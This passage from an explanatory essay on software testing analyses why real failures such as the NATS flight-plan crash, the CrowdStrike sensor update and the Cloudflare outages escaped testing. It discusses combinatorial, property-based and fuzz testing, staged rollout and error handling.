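Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty yes-or-no factors have more than a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair. But the tests in the table would miss a fault that appears only when all three answers are yes, because none of them has that combination. To catch it, testers would have to cover every combination of answers for each set of three factors.

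Data on past failures can help engineers decide how many factors to combine in a test. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) published such data, gathered at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. They examined fault reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 70% to 97% of the failures, depending on the type of software, and no failure needed more than six.

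The NATS failure involved six attributes, which puts it at the extreme end of that range, and pairwise tests would probably have missed it. But six yes-or-no attributes have only 64 combinations, and many of these are impossible because some attributes can occur only in a plan with a repeated name. A few dozen plans could therefore have covered every possible case, including the one that 400,000 test plans missed.

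But testers can combine only the factors they have listed, and to catch this fault they would have had to list repeated names and missing waypoints among perhaps dozens of others. NIST also observed the limit of six only in the software it studied, and other programs may have faults that take more factors to trigger. Fuzzing needs no such list, but random changes to a plan would rarely put two real waypoints with the same name in the right places. For this fault, the guide was a better source of tests than random changes or a list of factors.

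### Was the input anticipated, and was the specification right?

NATS had anticipated the condition, and its guide gave the right rule for it, so under the guide the failure to translate the French Bee plan was an implementation error. It was also a distributional failure with respect to the tests, because the testers had not anticipated the plan's full combination of attributes. No earlier plan had contained that combination either, so the error stayed hidden for five years.

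The shutdown that followed was a specification failure. Both systems stopped because they were designed to stop after a critical exception, and they had no way to set aside one bad plan and continue with the rest. If they could have done so, the missing code would have left staff with one plan to enter by hand.

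## CrowdStrike 2024 and the field that no test used

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because it used a data field that no test or earlier update had used. A single value in that field was enough to cause the crash, whereas the flight plan that stopped NATS's system needed six unusual attributes at once. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the source of the 8.5 million figure, puts it at less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were much wider than that percentage suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

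### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches a computer for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. To respond quickly to new attacks, CrowdStrike sends out small files of search patterns between sensor releases. The sensor's Content Interpreter compares these patterns with activity on the computer.

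CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 fields for this detection method, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

For each field, an update contains either a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything. In simplified form, the interpreter did this:

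```
for each field i from 1 to 21:
    if pattern[i] is not a wildcard:
        value = inputs[i]               # only 20 inputs exist
        compare value with pattern[i]
```

The interpreter did not try to read the missing value if field 21 held a wildcard. CrowdStrike released four such updates between 5 March and 24 April, and all of them worked. On 19 July it released two more, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. The interpreter read past the end of the list and tried to use the number there as a memory address. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed.

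CrowdStrike used a separate program, the Content Validator, to check updates before release. The validator treated the sensor as supplying 21 values, as specified in the definitions file, so it accepted the pattern for field 21.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update went out at 04:09 UTC and the company withdrew it at 05:27. Withdrawing it did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were online again.

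### Why 12 tests could not expose the fault

CrowdStrike's automated tests for the new feature used a fixed set of 12 cases, which engineers had selected to represent normal use. The engineers also chose the patterns by hand and put a wildcard in field 21 every time, so repeating the tests would have made no difference. A stress test in March, which used an update that matched any possible value, also passed.

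Choosing the tests at random from real updates would have given the engineers some chance of finding the fault. Suppose that 5% of real updates had a specific pattern in field 21. The probability that 12 random draws would all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.05)^{12} \approx 0.54$$

The engineers would therefore have missed the fault 54% of the time, and they would have needed 59 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. The 5% is an invented figure. In reality, none of the four updates before 19 July used the field, so a tester drawing from past updates could not have found the fault.

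Testing each field deliberately is much more efficient. Twenty-one tests, each using a specific pattern in a different field, would certainly have made the interpreter look for the missing value. The engineers would not have needed the combinatorial testing that suited the NATS case, because one field triggered the fault on its own. CrowdStrike now requires a test like this for every field.

### Why failures escape testing

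The CrowdStrike fault was easy to test for, but many other faults are hard to test for. Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, looked at 567 bug reports for the office suite OpenOffice, the content manager Nuxeo and plugins for the programming tool Eclipse. They studied 119 of them in detail and asked why testing had not caught each fault before release.

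They attributed 36 of the faults to weak testing. In one of these, a tool for comparing versions of files reported a conflict between two identical files, a basic case that its developers should have tried. The other 83 faults, or 70%, were in their judgement inherently hard to find before release. They sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Why testers miss the fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
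| Irreproducible conditions | Testers cannot create the conditions before release | A database tool ignored classes that used a Java feature introduced later |
| Unknown application conditions | No document mentions the case | A file tool failed on folders whose names ended in a space |
| Unknown environment conditions | Nobody has fully described how the surroundings behave | Under heavy load, a Java runtime reordered some operations |
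| Combinatorial explosion | There are too many combinations to try | A comparison failed on a link to a file that had moved |

Combinatorial explosion was the most common category in all three groups, reaching 73% in OpenOffice. The two kinds of unknown condition together made up 10% to 20%. Only two of the faults involved irreproducible conditions, though the researchers expect more of these in software that controls physical equipment.

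Most of the 83 faults depended on something outside the program. Files, databases and similar resources were involved in 49% of them, and the operating system in 20%. Of the 70 failures with enough information to count the steps needed to cause them, 54 took three or fewer once the program was in a vulnerable state. Testers looking for such faults may gain more from varying the program's environment than from writing longer tests.

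The 70% figure is less certain than it looks because the sample is small and "hard to find" depends on what the researchers thought testers could reasonably try. A program that generates random inputs may easily trigger a fault that a person would struggle to think of. For example, if it builds folder names from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, about one name in 95 ends in a space.

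### Stating a rule and generating the inputs

In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a tool generates the inputs. This differs from an ordinary test, where the programmer chooses an input and writes down the expected output. QuickCheck, a tool for the Haskell language, made property-based testing well known.

The two sorting postconditions from the section on formal verification would work as properties. A tool could generate 1,000 random lists, sort each one and check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. This test is much weaker than a proof, because it covers only those 1,000 lists, but an engineer can write it in a few minutes.

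For CrowdStrike, a useful property would have been that the interpreter can safely run any update the validator accepts:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    update = for each of the 21 fields, choose at random
             between a wildcard and a specific pattern
    if validator_accepts(update):
        run the interpreter with the sensor's real inputs
        check that it reads nothing outside the list of inputs
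```

Half of these updates would have a specific pattern in field 21. If the interpreter looks up every field that has one, the chance that 12 random updates all miss the fault is 1 in 4,096, compared with 54% in the earlier example. The chance is lower because random generation ignores how often real updates use the field. After finding a failure, many property-based tools also simplify the input. Here they would replace patterns with wildcards until only the one in field 21 was left, so an engineer could see the cause at once.

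The programmer still has to write the generator. A programmer who believed that field 21 should always hold a wildcard would probably write a generator that always put one there, and the tool would then run 1,000 tests that could not find the fault. The property can also be too weak, like the incomplete postconditions described earlier.

### From random characters to coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing requires less knowledge of the program. In its simplest form, the only rule is that the program must not crash or hang, whatever input it receives.

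The name "fuzzing" comes from a 1990 study by Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), line noise during remote logins had crashed programs, so the researchers fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities. *Verbesserung von OS- und Service-Fingerprinting mittels Fuzzing* (2014) reports that more than 24% of the programs crashed, while *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that about a third crashed or hung. The programs were in everyday use, and the researchers didn't need to know how they worked.

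*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) applied updated versions of the original tools to utilities written by AI agents, with random inputs of up to 100 megabytes. The main difficulty was distinguishing a program that had hung from one that was slow or waiting for more input. The researchers also had to isolate some programs, because random input to a command shell could reboot the machine.

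Purely random input often fails at the first check. If a program rejects every file that does not start with a particular four-byte code, only about one random file in 4.3 billion gets any further. Coverage-guided fuzzers overcome this by recording which parts of the code each input reaches:

1. Start with a small collection of inputs, such as a few valid files.
2. Choose one and mutate it, for example by changing a byte, deleting a section or joining it to part of another input.
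3. Run the program on the result and record which branches of the code it reaches.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, save the input for an engineer to examine.
5. If the input reached new code, add it to the collection. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the program checks the four-byte code one byte at a time. An input with the right first byte reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. If each mutation sets one of the four bytes to a random value, the fuzzer needs about 1,024 attempts to get each byte right, or about 4,096 for the whole code instead of 4.3 billion.

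A test can run a line of code without trying every dangerous value there. CrowdStrike's crash analysis shows that the sensor looked up fields with a shared function that took the field's number from the update. A test with a specific pattern in field 3 would already have run that function, so a request for field 21 might not have counted as new code. A fuzzer would still have had a good chance of producing that request by mutation, but only if it was mutating the updates. The sensor passed Microsoft's certification programme for Windows drivers, which includes fuzzing. CrowdStrike explains that the sensor used the update files that were current at the time. After the crash, the company fuzzed the patterns themselves.

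Fuzzers also miss many wrong answers. Of the 83 hard faults that Gazzola and colleagues studied, 44 produced no crash or error message, and a basic fuzzer would have recorded those runs as successes. Finding such faults requires checking a more specific property.

### When an attacker chooses the input

The failure formula in the first section weights each failing input by how often it occurs. This makes sense for accidents, but an attacker who knows of a failing input can send it every time. If an attacker can send any input, the formula becomes

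$$P(\text{failure}) = \max_x F(x)$$

This equals 1 if the program fails on even one input. Adams's 5,000-year faults are therefore safe to leave alone only if nobody gains by triggering them.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. PHP abandons a request that uses too much memory. In the first flaw, if the memory ran out at a particular point, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. The second flaw could leave PHP using memory that had belonged to an earlier request. In ordinary use, a request would very rarely run out of memory at the dangerous point, but an attacker can vary the request until it does, and then run their own code on the server.

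The people who knew of the memory problem underestimated it for years. Calif, the security firm that reported it in 2026, traces a related attack to 2004 in *php2shell*. It also cites a 2020 bug report about memory running out, which seemed harmless at the time. A PHP developer saw the first signs of the new flaw in 2024, but nobody had found a practical way to exploit it. Each proposed fix had drawbacks, and work repeatedly stalled. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The PHP project released the fixes on 21 October 2026, four days after Amazon recorded an attempted attack, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

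*The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) investigates why PHP's more than 20,000 test files and its fuzzer had missed this kind of flaw. The fuzzer started afresh after each request, but leftover data does harm only when a later request uses it. Some of the tests ran on debugging versions of PHP, which shut down differently from the version on real servers. A coverage-guided fuzzer also rarely makes memory run out at one particular point. The inputs were varied enough, but the test conditions differed from those in use, which is another kind of distribution shift.

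Bergmann therefore made memory run out at chosen points and checked a rule after each request: nothing still in memory may point to memory that PHP has just released. This rule is a property in the same sense as before, and Bergmann could check it without knowing where a fault might be. Bergmann first confirmed that the method could tell the vulnerable versions of PHP from the repaired ones. During a run meant to confirm a known bug, PHP crashed in an unexpected place, and the check identified a new flaw in the time zone code, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. PHP released a fix on 19 November.

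### AI systems that look for bugs

AI models can read source code and work out which unusual conditions would break it, instead of waiting for a mutation to produce them. Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported the memory flaw on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz did so on 24 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Since three groups reported the same weakness within two weeks, attackers with similar tools could probably have found it too.

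Calif had not expected to find anything critical, because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI. It succeeded after asking questions based on the 2004 attack. Calif considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the choice of model.

Results on other software are also striking:

- The company AISLE used an AI system to find all twelve of the new vulnerabilities that the encryption library OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026. It also found 13 of the 14 that received a 2025 identifier, as Schneier notes in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*.
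- In May, Ryan A. (2026), in *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*, described another flaw that Calif had found with AI. Two decades of heavy use had not brought it to light.
- GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found a way to take over a WordPress site in just over ten hours, at a cost of about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*.

Attackers can use these models too. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, notes that GPT-5.5 was generally available. Because such searches are now easy to run, developers should assume that someone will find a failing input, even one that is rare in normal traffic.

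Developers also have to confirm and repair what the models find. A two-month audit of PHP by human experts in 2024 produced 27 findings, 17 with security implications, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Between July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but people make every decision. The memory flaw took more than two months to fix even after it became the top priority. The team had known of the underlying problem since 2024, so faster searching would not have removed that delay.

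### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company sends a change to a few machines first, watches them, and widens the release only if they keep working properly. The first group is often called a canary. Because the change runs under real conditions, a staged rollout can expose failures caused by inputs that no one thought to test.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in this way, first to its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company classed the pattern files as configuration data, not code, and released them without these stages. The Stack, a technology news site, observed that CrowdStrike had relied on its validator instead of testing the updates on real machines.

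After the crash, CrowdStrike made changes at several points, most of which could have prevented the failure on their own:

| Change | Effect on a fault like this one |
|---|---|
| Count the fields and values when compiling the sensor | Engineers find the mismatch before releasing the sensor |
| Test a specific pattern in every field | The sensor crashes in the laboratory |
| Make the validator reject patterns for missing values | The update never leaves the company |
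| Test every new update, not just the first of its type | The update crashes a test machine |
| Check the list's length before reading from it | The customer's computer keeps running |
| Release updates in stages | A small group of computers crashes |

Staged rollout is the last item because it limits the damage without preventing the failure. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 10,000 computers and waited an hour, it would have seen the crashes and stopped. At most 10,000 computers would have failed, instead of 8.5 million.

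The method works less well for rare failures. If a fault affects one machine in 100,000, a canary group of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of revealing it, and a release to 8.5 million machines would cause about 85 failures. A larger first group is more likely to reveal the fault but puts more customers at risk. The group must also resemble the rest of the machines, because a canary of the company's own laptops may reveal little about hospital equipment.

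Staged rollout can also miss a fault that lies dormant. Sensor version 7.11 contained the mismatch when it went through every stage in February, but no computer crashed because no update used field 21 until July. Watching the early machines for longer would have helped only if CrowdStrike had waited almost five months. For the same reason, the method offers little protection against a security flaw that only an attacker would trigger. Staged rollout also depends on what engineers monitor. CrowdStrike now watches for crashes, slowdowns and sudden increases in false alarms, but a sensor that failed to detect an attack might show none of these signs.

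CrowdStrike created its fast update channel to protect customers from new attacks quickly, and each stage of a staged rollout delays that protection. Customers can now choose when and where to install these updates, so a hospital can wait, and a company under attack can install an update early and accept the extra risk.

### Was the input anticipated, and was the specification right?

CrowdStrike had expected updates to use field 21, since the definitions file provided the field for that purpose. The failure was an implementation error, because the definition was right and the engineers later corrected the code to supply all 21 values. As with the French Bee flight plan, it was also a distributional failure relative to the tests, because none had used a specific pattern in that field. Unlike NATS, which received the input that crashed its system from an airline, CrowdStrike wrote its own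 input and could have run it on a test machine before releasing it.

PHP's memory flaw was a distributional failure. PHP was never supposed to treat half-built data as valid, but its tests did not make memory run out at the dangerous points. Its developers knew from 2024 that this could happen, but they had not anticipated that an attacker could make it happen at will.

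## Cloudflare 2025 and a file larger than the software allowed

On 18 November 2025, many websites were unreachable for about three hours because Cloudflare's software stopped when it read a file with too many entries. Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that blocks attacks and speeds up delivery. Like CrowdStrike, the company had produced the file itself. CrowdStrike's sensor never checked whether the value it needed existed. Cloudflare's software did check the file's size, but it caused the outage by stopping when the file was too large.

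### How a permission change enlarged the file

Cloudflare's Bot Management system uses a machine-learning model to score each web request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. The model bases its score on traits of the request, called features, and a file lists which features to use. Attackers change their methods quickly, so a database query generated a new file every five minutes and Cloudflare sent it to every machine on its network.

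Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the fault to that query. It asked for the columns of a particular table but did not specify which database the table was in:

```
select name, type
from system.columns
where table = 'http_requests_features'
      # missing: and database = 'default'
order by name
```

The table existed in two databases, `default` and `r0`, but the query had returned only the columns in `default` because users could not see the descriptions of tables in `r0`. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began rolling out a permission change that made those descriptions visible, as part of an effort to control access more precisely. The query then listed the columns from both databases, and the file filled with duplicates.

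The proxy, the program that handles every request, reserved memory for 200 features in advance to save time. Only about 60 were in use, so the limit seemed generous, much as the 16-bit limit had on Ariane 4. The new file had more than 200. (Doubling 60 gives only 120. Prince writes that the number of rows more than doubled, but does not explain how it passed 200.)

The newer version of the proxy is written in the language Rust, in which a function that might fail returns either a value or an error. In simplified form, it did this:

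```
result = load_features(file)     # an error if there are more than 200
features = result.unwrap()       # takes the value, or stops if there is none
```

A programmer who writes `unwrap` is assuming that the error will not occur. When it did, the proxy returned error pages to visitors.

### Why the engineers suspected an attack

The permission change reached the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part of the cluster. If half the cluster had been updated, for example, each new file would have had an even chance of being bad. Cloudflare's network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again. Internal faults usually persist until someone fixes them, so this pattern looked more like waves of hostile traffic.

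A recent series of very large attacks on Cloudflare also supported that theory, as did the simultaneous failure of its status page, which another company hosted. The status page failure was a coincidence. The engineers also spent time on a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the proxy. They were not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an old file that worked.

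Rolling out the permission change in stages gave no protection because the stages applied to the database, not the file. A single updated database server could produce a bad file, which then went to every machine. The staging also made the fault harder to diagnose because it caused the alternation between good and bad files.

### Errors from one proxy and zeros from the other

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one, and both received the oversized file. The new proxy returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing, but those who used them to block bots turned away many real visitors.

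The old proxy did less damage overall, but its failure was harder to recognise because a score of zero looks like an ordinary result, unlike an error page. Marking the score as missing would have been safer, since each customer's rules could then have treated an unknown visitor differently from a suspected bot.

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem at Google, an outage that began when a monitor that was no longer registered reported a usage of "0" for the company's user-identification system. The system that allocates resources treated this as the expected load and cut the allocation, which disrupted YouTube, Gmail and other services.

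### Four responses to a broken assumption

When a program detects unacceptable input, the right response depends on how each option would affect the people who rely on the program.

| Response | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No output is better than a wrong one, and people can wait or use something else | The service must continue and every copy gets the same input |
| Reject the input and continue | Each input stands alone | Later inputs depend on the rejected one |
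| Keep the last good version | The old data is still nearly right | The newest entry matters most |
| Continue with reduced function | The missing function is optional | The missing function is a safeguard |

A radiotherapy machine that receives an impossible dose should stop, because the patient can come back later. Stopping was the wrong response for Ariane 5, whose guidance units followed a rule to shut down after any exception. The NATS system would have done better to reject the flight plan it couldn't process, since staff could have handled that one plan by hand. But if a bank's software skips a deposit it can't read, it may wrongly refuse the withdrawal that follows.

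Keeping the last good version of the feature file was the obvious choice, because a list of traits from five minutes earlier would have worked almost as well. Doing the same with a list of stolen passwords would be dangerous, because every minute of delay helps an attacker, so old data needs an age limit. Keeping old data can also help when the bad data comes from outside. On 5 May 2026, the registry for Germany's .de addresses published faulty security signatures, which made millions of domains unreachable. Cloudflare reports that its address-lookup service reduced the effect by continuing to serve stored answers.

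A machine that has just started may have no earlier version of the file to keep. Engineers must then decide whether the system should "fail open", which lets traffic through without the check, or "fail closed", which blocks it. Bot scoring should fail open because a website can usually tolerate some unscored bots for an hour, but a login check should fail closed. During the November outage, Cloudflare's login product, Access, could not authenticate most users, and it correctly showed them an error page instead of admitting them, despite the inconvenience.

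### Why internal files need checking

One of the first changes Prince announced was to treat Cloudflare's own configuration files as cautiously as user input. Programmers tend to trust internal files because they come from a colleague's program, not from someone who might want to cause harm. But in November, another team changed the database that the program generating the feature file read from. This made an old assumption about the query false, even though nobody had changed the program itself.

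Failures of this kind are common. Tang and colleagues examined 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services and attributed 11 of them to interactions between systems that each worked correctly by their own specifications. They also collected 120 cases from open-source software. In one, a storage system recorded the size of compressed files as −1, which stopped a data-processing program that required sizes of zero or more. Mismatched metadata, such as names, table structures and file properties, caused most of the cases that involved exchanging data. Cloudflare's query also returned metadata, in the form of a list of a table's columns.

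An internal file can also do more harm than one from a customer. A malformed request from one visitor normally affects only that visitor, but Cloudflare sent the same feature file to its whole network within minutes.

It helps to check such a file both before sending it and on arrival. The program that writes the file can compare it with the previous one, and a sudden doubling or a repeated name is reason enough to hold it back. The program that reads the file needs its own check, because the sender's may be missing or wrong:

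```
new = read_feature_file()
if new has 200 features or fewer, with no repeated names:
    current = new
else:
    alert the engineers          # and keep using current
```

*Code Orange*, the recovery plan Cloudflare (2025) published in December, identifies a second place where the company could have contained the failure. Even if the bot module had crashed, the main proxy could have let traffic through with a default classification.

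### Error handling and the worst failures

Cloudflare's outage fits a pattern that researchers had documented a decade earlier. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems, which store or process data across many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or data. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of 25% of the other failures.

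The 48 catastrophic failures break down as follows:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The program ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| The program shut everything down in response to too broad a class of errors | 8% |
| The handler contained only a note to finish it later | 2% |
| Other faulty handling that any test of that code would have exposed | 23% |
| Faulty handling of a situation the developers had not foreseen | 34% |
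| Not caused by error handling | 8% |

In one of the unfinished handlers, a programmer had left the comment "TODO". A rare restart triggered that handler on a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the operator had to log in to each one to stop the leftover processes. In another program, Yuan and colleagues found a handler with the comment "Will never happen". The code created a time range from a given moment to one unit later. Although this seemed certain to be valid, the range could end before it began, because adding one to the largest number the computer can store produces a negative number.

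The 92% figure needs some care because these systems are designed to survive the failure of individual parts, so a fault is unlikely to bring down the whole service unless the recovery code also fails. The sample also excludes errors that the software handled correctly, since nobody reports those, and 21 of the 48 cases came from a single database, HBase. The practical finding is more secure. Simple tests or code reviews could have caught all the faults in the first four rows of the table, which add up to 58%. Yuan and colleagues wrote a tool that searches for the three most trivial mistakes. It found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable practices in nine systems, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 reported to them.

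*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined 112 severe incidents caused by software bugs in Microsoft's Azure services over about six months in 2018. Faults in detecting and handling errors accounted for 31%, and conflicting assumptions about data formats for another 21%. When the error handler was at fault, it ignored the error in 35% of cases and overreacted in another 35%, as Cloudflare's new proxy did. Liu and colleagues counted all severe incidents, not only those that affected most users, so the 31% does not show that error handling had improved since 2014.

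### The argument against tolerating bad input

Keeping a service running despite bad input has a drawback, which internet engineers have debated for decades. Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early standards, advised programmers to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". The first version of this advice, known as the robustness principle, appeared in a 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol. Postel reasoned that people might interpret the specification differently, so programs should tolerate errors in what they receive.

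Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), argue that this tolerance causes trouble in the long run. If receivers accept a faulty message, its sender has no reason to fix it. Other programmers then have to accept the same fault, which eventually becomes part of the standard in practice. For example, some web servers dropped a secure connection if the browser's opening message ended with an empty field, although the standard allowed this. So many servers had the bug that browser developers had to arrange their messages to avoid it. Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which programs reject unspecified input with a clear error so that somebody notices and corrects the fault.

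After a change in January 2026, Cloudflare's address-lookup service began returning certain records in a different order, and Cloudflare found that some programs could no longer read the answers. The standards were ambiguous about the order, but those programs had come to rely on the usual one.

This objection is stronger against silently ignoring bad input than against keeping a service running. Thomson and Schinazi want software to recover from defects without interrupting unrelated work, and serving a web page is mostly unrelated to scoring bots. They also describe a case where a standard was too strict. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and its standard once required a router to reset the whole connection after one invalid update. Many operators discarded only the affected route instead, and a later standard adopted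 precise rules for a similar approach.

Inside one company, engineers can also have the software report a bad file without shutting down. The proxy can keep using the old file and page the team that produced the new one, who have the authority to fix it. On the open internet, the receiver often can't make the sender fix a bad message, so refusing it may be the only warning the sender will heed. Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that people can update promptly. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the advice, approved it broadly but not unanimously.

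When the proxy keeps the old version, people may stop paying attention to the alerts. If it had used the same feature file for a month, customers' protection from new bots would have worsened without any visible failure. An alert therefore needs an owner and a deadline.

### The December outage

Cloudflare had not finished its repairs when its network failed again on 5 December 2025. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*). Engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They released the main change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle it, so they turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds.

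To do this they used a killswitch, which disables a misbehaving rule. They had used it before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the rule's results and crashed because there were none. The fault had been in the code for years. This time the new proxy was unaffected, so the two outages do not show that either version was safer in general.

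Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends killswitches, because every system will eventually behave unexpectedly and operators need ways to adjust it while it runs. Engineers therefore have good reason to test each killswitch on every type of rule before an emergency.

### Did Cloudflare's changes help?

In May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced in *Code Orange: Fail Small is complete* that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic reversal if errors rise. If a program cannot read a new file, it uses the last good one. If there is none, it fails open or closed, as engineers decided in advance for that product. Programmers may no longer use `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and an AI system reviews all code for violations. This rule resembles the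 simple checks that Yuan and colleagues recommended.

One part of this programme itself caused an outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks on their behalf. Engineers were replacing a risky manual procedure for removing these addresses with an automatic one. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the new software was meant to request only the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter with an empty value. The server ignored the empty filter and returned every block, and the software began deleting them. An engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Including the time needed to restore everything, the outage lasted more than six hours.

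Hochstein (2026) observes in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that the engineers were automating a dangerous task to make it safer when they hit an undiscovered bug in the automation. Three-quarters of the blocks survived because the program worked through them gradually, giving people time to intervene. A check on the list would have been better, since a routine cleanup should not suddenly apply to every customer. Tuber and Trumic planned a safeguard to halt withdrawals that are too fast or too broad.

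There is little evidence from after May. In August 2026, Cloudflare's list of post-mortems had no incident later than the May announcement, but the list was incomplete, since it also left out the February outage. outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues in EU region* (2026) records a partial failure on 20 November that affected customers' control panels but not the delivery of stored files. Even a year without a major outage would not prove much, because Cloudflare had gone more than six years without one on that scale before November 2025, under the old procedures. A better reason to expect improvement is that the new rules address the exact steps that failed.

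The 17 days between the first two outages also left little time to rebuild such a system. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examined 1,302 tasks and 2,203 code reviews at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and found that engineers gave high priority to changes prompted by incidents and completed most of them, but on average no faster than other changes. A company may therefore need a temporary measure, such as the freeze on network changes that Cloudflare imposed after the second outage.

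### Was the input anticipated, and was the specification right?

Cloudflare's engineers had written a check for files with more than 200 features, but they did not expect the database to produce one. The query relied on an assumption about its environment that Cloudflare's own permission change made false. The software also had no rule for serving traffic without a valid new file, and Cloudflare adopted one only afterwards. The November outage was therefore both a distributional failure and a specification failure.

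The December outage was an implementation error, since the killswitch should have disabled any rule safely. It was also a distributional failure, because nobody had tried the killswitch on that type of rule. The February incident was a specification failure, because the program that sent the empty filter and the server that received it handled it differently, and their shared format did not define which was right. The tests missed this because they followed the steps a customer would take and never ran the cleanup program on its own.

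## Driverless cars and road situations outside the design

Cloudflare's software could check with a single comparison whether its feature file had more than 200 entries. No check that simple can establish whether the road ahead is closed, or whether the shape beside a parked van is a person about to step out. Engineers who build driverless cars therefore often use examples where other programmers would write rules. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, filed at least five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, involving school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers directing traffic.

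### Why nobody can write down what a pedestrian is

The specification for a sorting program takes two lines. A specification for recognising pedestrians could start just as simply, by requiring the program to mark each person on or near the road in every camera image. But the program receives each image as millions of brightness values, and nobody knows how to define "person" in terms of those. A rule that defined a person as an upright shape with two legs would miss someone in a wheelchair or kneeling to change a tyre, and would accept a life-size figure on a poster.

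Engineers collect examples instead. People label the images, and a training program then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make its average error on the examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output, and L measures how far the output is from the label. The formula is exact, but it covers only the average of L over the examples, so it does not specify what the model should do with an image unlike any of them.

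Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe an AI system's specification as implicit in the choice of data and training objective. They ask what engineers can verify the system against if nobody has written an explicit specification, and they point out that no practical dataset can cover every event in a real physical environment. Labelling instructions are also part of the specification. Someone must decide whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the model learns that decision.

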